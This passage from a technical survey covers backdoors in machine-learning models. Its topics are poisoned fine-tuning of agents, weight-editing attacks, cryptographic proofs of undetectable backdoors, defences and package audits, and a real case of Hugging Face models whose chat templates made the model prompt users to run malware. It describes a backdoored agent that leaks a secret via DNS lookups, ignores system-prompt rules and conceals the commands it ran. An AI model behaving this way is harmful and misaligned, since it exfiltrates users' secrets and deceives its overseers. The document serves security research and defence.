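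The clean training set had about 4,000 traces. With 40 poisoned traces the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked 1.0% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97.1% of the time. The jump is steep, so the exact threshold probably varies between training runs. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47.0% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. A second agent, which browsed websites, was trained on 45,000 examples. For that agent, 454 poisoned examples gave 99.1% success, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

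Each training run took eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, 5 to 6 hours on the shop task and 15 to 20 hours on the web task. An attacker who only contributes traces doesn't pay for this, because the developer does the training. The attacker may not need to contribute traces either. In another version, Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in a tool or web page used by the agent that was collecting the data. The agent followed them, and the record of it doing so went into the training set. The same planted text then worked on the trained agents 100% of the time on the shop task and 91.7% on the web task, compared with 17% and 41% without that training.

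The paper reports that poisoned agents consistently match clean ones at their ordinary work, but its figures are slightly less favourable to the attacker. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed 41.7% of shop tasks after clean fine-tuning and between 35.4% and 39.1% after poisoned fine-tuning. Each figure is uncertain by about 2.6 points, so no single gap is conclusive, but the poisoned agents scored lower every time. A recipient has no cleanly fine-tuned agent to compare with the poisoned one, and the original model completed only 22.6% of the tasks, so the poisoned agent looks like an improvement.

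### What further clean training does

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a developer downloads the agent and fine-tunes it on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the shop agent's backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. The web agent's backdoor worked every time, even after training on a clean version of the data the attacker had poisoned.

These backdoors were unusually strong because the attacker had poisoned 50% of the shop data and 25% of the web data, many times more than the attack needs. For the shop agent, the clean training also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times smaller than the poisoned training did. The result shows that a heavily trained backdoor survives gentle retraining, which is a weaker finding than the paper's summary suggests.

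In a more worrying test, researchers took an agent trained with 5% poisoning and gave it three rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, and an agent can leak data and still complete its task, so the reward never discouraged the leak.

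Clean training can activate a backdoor. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes an attack in which the backdoor is dormant when the recipient inspects the model. Neural networks tend to recover suppressed behaviour during later training, so the backdoor returns when the recipient fine-tunes the model on harmless data, with no further action by the attacker.

### An agent that leaks a secret on its first turn

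In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a backdoor into Qwen3-8B in about three hours on a single computer with an Apple M2 Max chip. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. The attacker can ship these numbers as a separate adapter file or merge them into the weights. Haryati and Zychlinski also cite a similar attack on a coding agent, for which the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 on training.

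The trigger is a situation, so no user has to type a particular phrase. If the model has a tool for running commands, it uses its first turn to read a secret stored on the machine and send it out. The secret leaves as a series of domain-name lookups, which many sandboxes permit even when they block other network traffic. The model then answers the user's question normally. (The secrets in the experiment were fake.)

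The training set had 1,847 examples. About three quarters contained the leak, and the rest taught the model to do nothing when it had no such tool or when the conversation was already under way. Haryati and Zychlinski tried five tool formats under nine machine conditions, and the model behaved as the attacker intended in all 45 combinations. System prompts that forbade unrequested commands failed in all 20 trials. When asked what it had run, the model disclosed nothing in 10 trials.

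On a short test of ordinary chat and coding, the backdoored model passed all 12 tasks and the original passed 11, but 12 tasks are too few to reveal a modest loss in performance. Anyone who tried the model only as a chatbot would see no sign of the backdoor. The leak is recorded in the tool log, though, and the command was identical all 42 times the model issued it. A lookup server that answered only for approved domains stopped the secret from getting out. The experiments did not test how long the backdoor would last under further clean fine-tuning.

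### Replacing a narrow strip of the network

An attacker without the original training data can fine-tune the model on substitute data. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) report nearly 100% attack success with this method. Other attackers don't retrain the model.

Qi, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), overwrite a narrow strip that runs through an image classifier from its first layer to its last. The attacker needs to know the architecture but not the current weights. They first train a tiny network s, often just one channel wide, to minimise the average of

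(s(x) − 0)² + λ(s(T(x)) − a)²

where x is a clean image, T(x) is the same image with the trigger, a is a large number and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result outputs about 0 for clean images and about a for triggered ones. The attacker copies it over one strip of the victim's network, sets the connections between the strip and the rest to zero, and connects its output to the target class. Suppose an image of a car scores 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird". If a is 20, the trigger raises "bird" to 22.

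This is a trigger detector like TrojanNet, but it occupies a strip of the existing network, which in VGG-16 was less than 0.05% of the model. The attack success rate was above 99% on every architecture tested, but the drop in clean accuracy varied widely.

| Network | Accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Accuracy lost on ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
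| Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.6 points | not run |
| ResNet-110 / ResNet-101 | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.4 points | 13.6 points |

These are median losses. MobileNet-V2 is a compact network with little spare capacity, so losing even one channel per layer lowers its accuracy. The method should also leave a detectable chain of channels whose connections to neighbouring channels are exactly zero, which is unlikely to occur in an honestly trained network. An auditor could search for such a chain without knowing the trigger.

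Qi and colleagues also showed that malware can make the replacement while the computer loads the model. The file on disk then stays intact, so checking it against a published hash would not detect the change.

### Handcrafted weights

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adapt the edit to each model, which requires reading its weights and running 50 to 250 sample images through it. The attacker looks for neurons that the model can lose without becoming less accurate, and picks those that already respond differently when the trigger is present. The attacker then increases their incoming weights to widen that difference, and connects them to the target class.

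The attacker also protects the backdoor from fine-tuning by setting each chosen neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that the neuron outputs roughly zero on clean images. Training changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The chosen neurons' weights have almost no effect on clean images, so fine-tuning on those images leaves the attacker's values almost unchanged.

Across four datasets and four architectures, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. The edit took a few minutes on simple networks and an hour on a complex face-recognition model. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% success with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for comparable results.

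Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for five passes over clean data from the original task. The handcrafted backdoors still worked on 88% to 100% of triggered images, compared with 82% to 100% for backdoors made by poisoning. But in the road-sign test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, which retrained a model for German signs on Belgian ones, a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass. A new task probably changes the neurons' ordinary activity enough to undo the protection.

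Pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Handcrafted backdoors survived it better than poisoned ones on photographs of house numbers, but worse on CIFAR-10, where the handcrafted backdoors' success rate fell to between 81% and 90%.

### A backdoor made without data

Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), dispense with sample images too. Their method, DFBA, changes one neuron in each layer. The first acts as a switch:

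s(x) = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where x₁ to xₙ are the pixels the trigger covers, w₁ to wₙ are the neuron's weights for them, b is its bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker makes the neuron ignore all other pixels. The trigger is white (1) wherever the weight is positive and black (0) wherever it is negative, which gives the largest sum any image can produce. The bias is then set so that only sums very close to that maximum get through.

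In the paper's example with nine weights, the largest possible sum is 2.4. If b is −2.3, the trigger gives 0.1. A plain white patch sums to 1.1, and adding b makes this negative, so the switch outputs zero. The altered neurons in later layers amplify the 0.1 until it determines the class.

The edit is fast because nothing needs training. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that a data-free attack of this kind took 73.3 milliseconds on a model with 200 classes. Cao and colleagues report 100% attack success and a loss of less than 3% in clean accuracy.

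They also prove that certain defences cannot detect or remove the backdoor, under assumptions they call mild. Those assumptions don't always hold in practice. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced DFBA's success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 10.1%. The DFBA model's clean accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 94.8% for a model without the backdoor in the same paper, although the two may not have started from the same weights.

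Their own attack, Grond, takes the opposite approach and uses a full training run to hide the backdoor. After every pass through the data, it finds the weights that look most like part of a backdoor and resets them to their layer's average. The network then has to relearn the trigger in a form spread over many neurons.

| Treatment of the model | BadNets success | DFBA success | Grond success |
|---|---|---|---|
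| None | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.0% | 10.1% | 94.3% |
| Four pruning methods | 1.1–71.7% | 0.0–9.6% | 85.2–99.7% |
| Four specialised fine-tuning methods | 2.8–76.0% | 5.2–100% | 80.1–99.9% |

DFBA survived two of the specialised methods completely, but an attacker who uses it can't know which treatment the recipient will try. Grond gives much more consistent results but requires a whole training run.

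### The methods compared

The table below adds the figures for add-on parts from earlier sections. Empty cells mean that the studies give no measurement.

| Method | Access needed | Training data needed | Computation | Effect on clean accuracy | What the recipient could see | After fine-tuning or a new wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (BadNets) | training data | 5–20% of the set poisoned | about a tenth of the original training time | 0.3–3.4 points lower | no separate part | 44% success after fine-tuning |
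| Poisoned fine-tuning (shop agent) | fine-tuning data | 100 poisoned traces in about 4,000 | 8 A100s for 5–6 hours | 2.6–6.3 points lower | no separate part | over 90% success after fine-tuning |
| Poisoned fine-tuning (secret-leaking agent) | weights | 1,847 examples | one M2 Max for 3 hours | 12 of 12 tasks passed; original 11 | adapter file, unless merged; command in the tool log | |
| Weight editing (subnet replacement) | architecture; permission to write weights | a few unlabelled images | | 0.2–13.6 points lower | a strip cut off from the rest | |
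| Weight editing (handcrafted) | weights | 50–250 images | minutes to an hour | up to about 3 points lower | no separate part | 88–100% success after fine-tuning |
| Weight editing (DFBA) | weights | none | 73 milliseconds | under 3 points lower | one altered neuron per layer | 10% success after fine-tuning |
| Attached trigger detector (TrojanNet) | network definition and weights | none from the model's own task | seconds to attach | 0–0.1 points lower | extra branch and merge layer | |
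| Graph edit (ShadowLogic) | graph file | none | | no change | extra operations | 100% success after fine-tuning |
| Template edit | template | none | | 1.7 points difference on average | extra lines of text | a clean template removes it |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Replacing the wrapper removes only the template backdoor, because all the others are inside the network.

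### Are add-on parts cheaper and stealthier?

Attaching an add-on part clearly takes less computation than training, but not necessarily less than editing weights. Editing weights with DFBA needs no data and takes a fraction of a second, so it is at least as quick as attaching TrojanNet. Even training takes little computation at the scale of the secret-leaking agent, and a developer who is going to train a model anyway adds almost none by including a hundred poisoned traces. An attacker may therefore care more about which files they can change than about how much computation the attack takes.

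Add-ons are usually harder to detect than weight edits in ordinary accuracy tests. An all-or-nothing condition in a template or graph leaves answers to clean inputs unchanged, while every weight-editing method in the table reduces accuracy. A recipient who reads the files can find the extra lines or operations, although the developers in the user study by Langford and colleagues usually failed to recognise them.

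Changing the weights adds no separate part to the model, but it can leave statistical traces. A classifier's last layer computes the score of class i as wᵢ·f + bᵢ, where f is the list of features from the earlier layers and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for that class. A trigger changes f by δ. For the target class to score highest, its wᵢ·δ must be large or its bias must be high, and either can make that class look different from the others. Yu and colleagues built a scanner that examines only the last layer's weights and biases. On a collection with more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, it caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model.

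The collection included models with directly edited weights as well as poisoned ones, so an attacker who avoids training may still be detected. But the method relies on a fixed list of classes, one of which the attacker favours, and a language model that leaks a secret through a tool has no such class. Boisvert and colleagues tried a different monitor on their agents, Watch the Weights, which compares the agent's internal activity with the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of ordinary shop tasks and all the ordinary web tasks.

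Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy of the originals reveals any edit, however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. This check works when a re-uploader claims to be distributing the official model unchanged, so an attacker who makes that claim would do better to leave the weights alone and alter the template. The check is much less useful when the supplier openly describes the model as fine-tuned, because the weights are supposed to differ and an attacker can hide a backdoor among the legitimate changes.

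## When a backdoor provably cannot be detected

A scanner that catches 97% of the backdoored models in a collection may still miss one built by an attacker who has studied the scanner. Cryptographers have therefore asked whether any efficient test can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. For some kinds of model, they have proved that no efficient test can, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe.

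### What "undetectable" means

The definitions come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

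Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first produces a backdoored model f̃ and a key. The second takes an input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ on which f̃ gives the answer the attacker wants. The trigger can therefore differ from one input to the next.

Detection is a guessing game. An auditor receives either f̃ or an honestly trained model f and runs a test A, which outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

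|Pr[A(f̃) = 1] − Pr[A(f) = 1]|

is negligible. This difference is the test's advantage. For example, a test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 55% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.05. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, where n is a security setting such as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power.

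A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it using only inputs and outputs, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with the full architecture and every weight.

A backdoor is non-replicable if watching the attacker use it gives outsiders negligible help in using it themselves. An outsider who has the model and can obtain altered versions of many inputs must have at most a negligibly better chance of making a new altered input than an outsider who has only the model. The definition makes this comparison because small changes can flip an ordinary classifier's answer even without a backdoor.

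### A classifier that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version of the backdoor. The attacker divides the input's values into n groups, and the model checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. This gives n bits, which the model compares with a secret string. If all n bits match, it outputs an answer written into one reserved input value. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker changes at most one value per group, plus the reserved one.

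If the attacker picks the secret string at random, any given query passes the check with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 128 that is about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, so an auditor who sends a trillion queries has at most about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding the backdoor.

The weakness of this version is that the secret string is in the model, so anyone who reads the model can use the backdoor. A digital signature removes that weakness. The attacker holds a signing key, which creates signatures, and puts only the matching verification key in the model. The verification key can check a signature but not create one. The input now has three parts: w is most of its content, y is one bit that states the desired answer, and σ is space for a signature. The backdoored model is

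f̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) if it is not.

The two possible answers are +1 and −1. Setting y = 0 requests +1, and setting y = 1 requests −1. In the loan example, the company would sign the application and hide the signature in digits that nobody looks at.

This construction follows the same switch formula as TrojanNet. The signature check is the trigger detector h, the requested answer (−1)^y is the payload g, and the original classifier f is unchanged. The attack is thus a wrapper that adds a trigger detector to a clean model. An attacker can write the check as ordinary code or build it from network operations.

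An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which f̃ and f differ, which is infeasible even for someone who has read the verification key. Each signature is valid for only one combination of w and y, so captured examples don't help anyone make new ones, although resending a captured input would still work. The proof involves no experiment, covers any classifier, and needs only the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

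A white-box audit can expose this backdoor because the signature check is an extra component that can override the output. The auditor can delete the check without being able to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a four-layer network, which would look more natural than a block of cryptographic code, but they don't prove that an auditor would miss it.

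### Tampered randomness

The same paper also gives two backdoors that survive a white-box audit, both for networks with a single hidden layer. One is for a method called random Fourier features, where the model computes

f(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while the random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ stay fixed. The attacker trains the model honestly on the customer's data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if the terms of the sum were 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, they become −0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, so the total changes from 0.7 to −0.7 and the model gives the opposite answer.

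Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The second backdoor works in a network with random ReLU neurons and relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a small pattern hidden in random data.

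Neither result includes an experiment or covers a deep network. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy, because the key is the difference between x′ and x. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the more damaging criticism that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the key does, so the key gives the attacker no special power.

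### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, hide the backdoor by obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. They assume that even an honest supplier obfuscates each model before release, to protect trade secrets or private training data. The supplier trains the network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network.

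The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, this kind of obfuscation makes it infeasible to tell which one an obfuscated copy came from. A backdoored model doesn't behave identically to the honest one, so this property alone is not enough, and the proof also needs the assumption behind digital signatures. The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination the 2022 paper had left as an open problem.

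Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Text has no unimportant final digits that could hide a key, so they use steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

The theorem compares one obfuscated model with another. Packages on model hubs do not normally contain obfuscated circuits of this kind, so a recipient who expects an ordinary network could reject one simply because it is obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the method is still far too inefficient for practical use.

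### Sparse secrets in trained weights

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) brought the white-box approach closer to real packages. Its attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts with an already trained image classifier. The classifier must end in fully connected layers, where each output depends on every input. The attacker does not change the earlier layers, which turn the image into a list of features.

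The attacker picks a secret direction s that involves only a few features, about √d out of d. In a layer with 400 inputs, that means 20 of them, and there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 20 from 400. An optimisation then finds a faint pattern that pushes an image's features along s while changing each pixel by at most 24 on a scale of 255. Finally, the attacker edits some of the weights. If w is the list of weights leading into one neuron, the edited list is

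w + η + ξs

where η is random noise and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the neuron responds to the secret direction. The edited neurons pass the signal from layer to layer, and in the last layer the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target class.

The proof compares this model with a reference model whose weights are w + η, which has the noise but no secret. The models differ only in that the changes to the backdoored weights vary slightly more along s. Detecting a little extra variation along an unknown sparse direction is called the sparse PCA problem, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it when the variation is small enough. Under that assumption, the advantage of any efficient test shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, though the theorem does not give the rate.

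Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference model is a fair comparison because the noise changes almost none of its predictions, so a sound detector would have to accept it. But an honest supplier has no obvious reason to add the noise, and the theorem doesn't rule out a test that recognises the noise.

The attack was tested on three networks and three image sets, with ten runs for each combination. The table gives average results for two of the networks.

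| Images | Network | Original accuracy | With noise only | With backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Everyday objects | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
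| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. However, the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points, while the noise alone did not measurably lower it. A recipient who knew the original model's accuracy could often detect the backdoor with an ordinary accuracy test. Because this test is efficient, the guarantee for very wide layers evidently does not hold for a network of this size. The Vision Transformer's accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 points, which is much harder to notice.

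### Undetectable with unlimited computing power

The white-box results above assume the auditor has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee, which holds however much the auditor can compute. They measure the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have.

Their models must meet three conditions:

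- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers that has fewer rows than columns, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers neither shrink nor magnify differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The attacker chooses a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix at random from among the rows whose product with z is almost zero. For example, the product of the row (0.7, −0.3, 1.5, 0.5) and z = (1, −1, −1, 1) is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. This row turns the input (10, 20, 30, 40) into 66, and adding z to the input, which gives (11, 19, 29, 41), still produces 66. Since every row's product with z is almost zero, the network gives almost the same output for any input x and for x + z.

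The key lets the attacker produce a second input that the model treats as nearly identical to the first, but it doesn't let the attacker choose a label. This could cause a false match in a system that compares outputs. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. The backdoor is undetectable even without that assumption.

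The distance between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n) for a first-layer matrix with m rows and n columns, so it is small only if the layer compresses the input heavily. A simple test gets close to the detection limit set by this distance. The auditor sums the squares of the matrix's entries, and the total tends to be slightly low for a backdoored matrix.

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, using a 256 by 784 matrix. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier named the item correctly about 89% of the time. Adding a scaled-up version of z to a picture of a boot changed the network's output less than replacing it with a picture of another boot did. At this size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little. By the paper's formulas, the sum of squares without the backdoor averages 200,704,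 with a standard deviation of about 634, and the backdoor lowers the average by about 256. An auditor using that sum alone would guess correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper leaves a precise estimate for concrete cases like this to future work.

In separate tests on a single layer, three search algorithms looked for a substitute for the secret z. Multiplying the matrix by the true z gave a result 200 to 400 million times smaller than multiplying it by the best substitute. The secrets in these tests were too strong for the statistical guarantee to apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could find such secrets, but they have not proved it.

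### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A recipient may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) bases such a defence on an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user can still compute 7 + 5 reliably without knowing which inputs cause errors. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 7 + 40 and 5 − 40. The program returns 47 and 65, then adds them to get 12. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result. With 101 repetitions, the chance that most of them contain an error is about 1%.

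For a model that predicts a number, the paper applies the same idea to data in which the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To predict the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with x*, chosen so that each one alone looks like an ordinary random input. The backdoored model is probably right about both, because it must be accurate on most inputs to pass a basic test. If it predicts 30 at distance 10 from x* and 50 at distance 20, the straight line through those points gives 10 at x*. The defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the results. An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the model's answer at x*, or everywhere near it, because the defender almost never queries the model in that region.

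This is an advantage over randomised smoothing, a defence that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. Smoothing works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

The method needs only black-box access, and it works however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. It has three conditions:

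- The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The defender must know how the inputs are distributed. In the linear case, they are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes.
- The true answers must follow a simple rule, which the defender generally has to assume.

Besides linear functions, the paper covers polynomials and a class of functions of yes/no inputs that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender can build a complete clean model instead of correcting one prediction at a time. In the basic linear method, however, correction can amplify small errors in the model in proportion to the number of input values.

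No one has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions in English follows a rule of this kind. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work on practical models.

### What the theorems mean for ordinary packages

The signature construction applies most directly to packaged models. A supplier could add the signature check to the wrapper or graph of almost any classifier. A recipient who has only network access therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by sending queries, however many they send. A recipient who can read the files has a better chance of finding one, because verifying signatures in images serves no legitimate purpose in, for example, a road-sign classifier.

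Inspecting the weights is still useful despite the white-box theorems. None of them covers a language model released as ordinary, unobfuscated weights, and the one that covers standard image classifiers compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has noise deliberately added. Older attack methods still leave traces that scanners can find. But no theorem rules out undetectable backdoors in ordinary networks, so a clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of attack that the scanner can recognise.

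The guarantee for Sparse Backdoor holds even if the auditor has the original weights. Comparing them with the distributed weights shows that the model has been changed, which exposes a re-uploader who claims to be distributing the official model. But if the sparse PCA problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient test can reliably distinguish changes that contain a secret direction from random noise.

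Even a backdoor that no test can find before deployment may have visible effects once someone triggers it, like the commands that the secret-leaking agent left in its tool log.

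## Inspecting the files, and what inspection has found on public hubs

The attackers whom researchers have caught on public model hubs put extra bytes, scripts and instructions in files that anyone could have opened, and they did not need cryptography to do it. A static audit, which reads a package without running it, can find such additions before the model loads. Its results hold only for the exact files the auditor read, so the auditor should first record the hub's identifier for that version.

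### Files and bytes

The audit begins with a list of every file, its size and its real format. File extensions are a poor guide to the format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,265 Hugging Face files that had no valid scan result and whose extensions suggested pickle, and found that 580 of them did not need pickle.

The size of a weights file alone can show that a model is fake. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a repository whose uploader advertised a small Qwen2 language model. The configuration implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

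The auditor then accounts for every byte inside each file. A GGUF file lists the position and size of each array of weights, so anyone can calculate where the file should end. If the weights start at byte 6 million and the last array ends 5,200 million bytes later, the file should end at byte 5,206 million. Anything beyond that point, apart from a little padding, needs an explanation, because the programs that run GGUF files never read it. A safetensors file with such an addition would not load, because the format's loader rejects any file whose arrays do not fill it exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

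This step catches appended programs, missing weights and undeclared files, but not malicious content stored where the file is expected to hold data. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 technique that writes malware into the least significant bits of the weights. The step misses this malware because every byte belongs to a declared array.

### Formats and code that run on loading

The next step is to refuse any format that can execute code when it loads, especially pickle. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files in its restricted mode by default, which blocks ordinary pickle malware. Refusing pickle does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

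The rule also excludes some popular models. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. As a compromise, *PickleBall* proposes a loader that allows only the functions a particular model library needs, but the loader failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in the paper's own evaluation.

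Some packages also contain Python code, usually because a configuration file cannot describe the network's unusual design. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) collected around 45,000 repositories with such code from five hubs for *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

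An auditor can begin with the configuration file, which names the Python files to load, and follow every import from there. Code that defines a neural network seldom has a good reason to open a network connection, start another program or read passwords. The auditor should also compare the code with the original developer's to find anything a re-uploader has added. Siddiq and colleagues describe how a trusted account can be hijacked, and the comparison would miss malicious code if the attacker also replaced the reference copy.

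Reading the code catches blatant malware but is less reliable against code that resembles ordinary engineering, such as the secret-stealing training code that 30 AI reviews missed.

### Templates, graphs and weights

The remaining steps compare parts of the package with the original developer's release, starting with the chat template. A package can contain more than one template. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, recommends checking the template shown in a repository's public metadata against the one inside the GGUF file. The software applies the GGUF file's template without showing it to the user. Comparing templates with the original catches later insertions but misses any instruction the original developer included.

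For an ONNX file, the auditor can compare the graph with a fresh export of the official model, although harmless differences can appear because exporters combine operations differently. A more targeted test is to look for extra paths from input to output. In a typical image classifier, every path from input to output passes through the first learned layer, so the auditor deletes that layer from a copy of the graph and checks whether any path remains. One would remain in a model with TrojanNet, DeepPayload or the ShadowLogic backdoor described earlier, because each reads the raw image directly.

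The path test can also flag harmless networks that add the input back to the output, such as some that sharpen photographs. It would miss a trigger detector that reads the first layer's output instead of the raw image. Neither graph check covers the weights or the compiler. For GGUF and safetensors files, the auditor has to check the program or Python code that supplies the graph.

Finally, the auditor compares hashes of the weights with those of the official release. Hashing each array is more useful than hashing the whole file, because a new template changes the file's hash even if every weight is the same. If the uploader describes the model as unchanged, a mismatch reveals any edit to the weights, including those made by DFBA and Sparse Backdoor. A match shows that the weights are the original developer's, but the developer could have planted a backdoor before release. The method does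 not work on a fine-tuned or quantised model, whose weights should differ from the original. It also needs a trustworthy source for the reference hash, such as a signed release.

### Five malicious GGUF models

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Their download counters stood at 2,428 the next day. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a model several times.

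An account named Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file ended with a hidden Windows program that could steal browser passwords, record the screen and give the attacker remote control. The program could not start by itself, because software that runs GGUF files ignores everything after the weights. The attacker therefore used the chat template to instruct the model to begin every reply with a certain command. If a user copied that command into a terminal, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The attack did not exploit a software flaw or change the weights.

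The attack was harder to catch because Mir2k added the malicious templates after uploading the models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, replaced both templates on 26 November, and replaced them again about nine hours later. Someone who compared the templates with the originals on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, and could have received the malicious version with the next update. Copies downloaded before the first replacement contain the program but not the instruction that leads users to start it.

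A check of the byte regions would have exposed both files from the day of upload, but antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag them. In one file, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. In the other, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a tool that read only the last few kilobytes of the file would have missed it.

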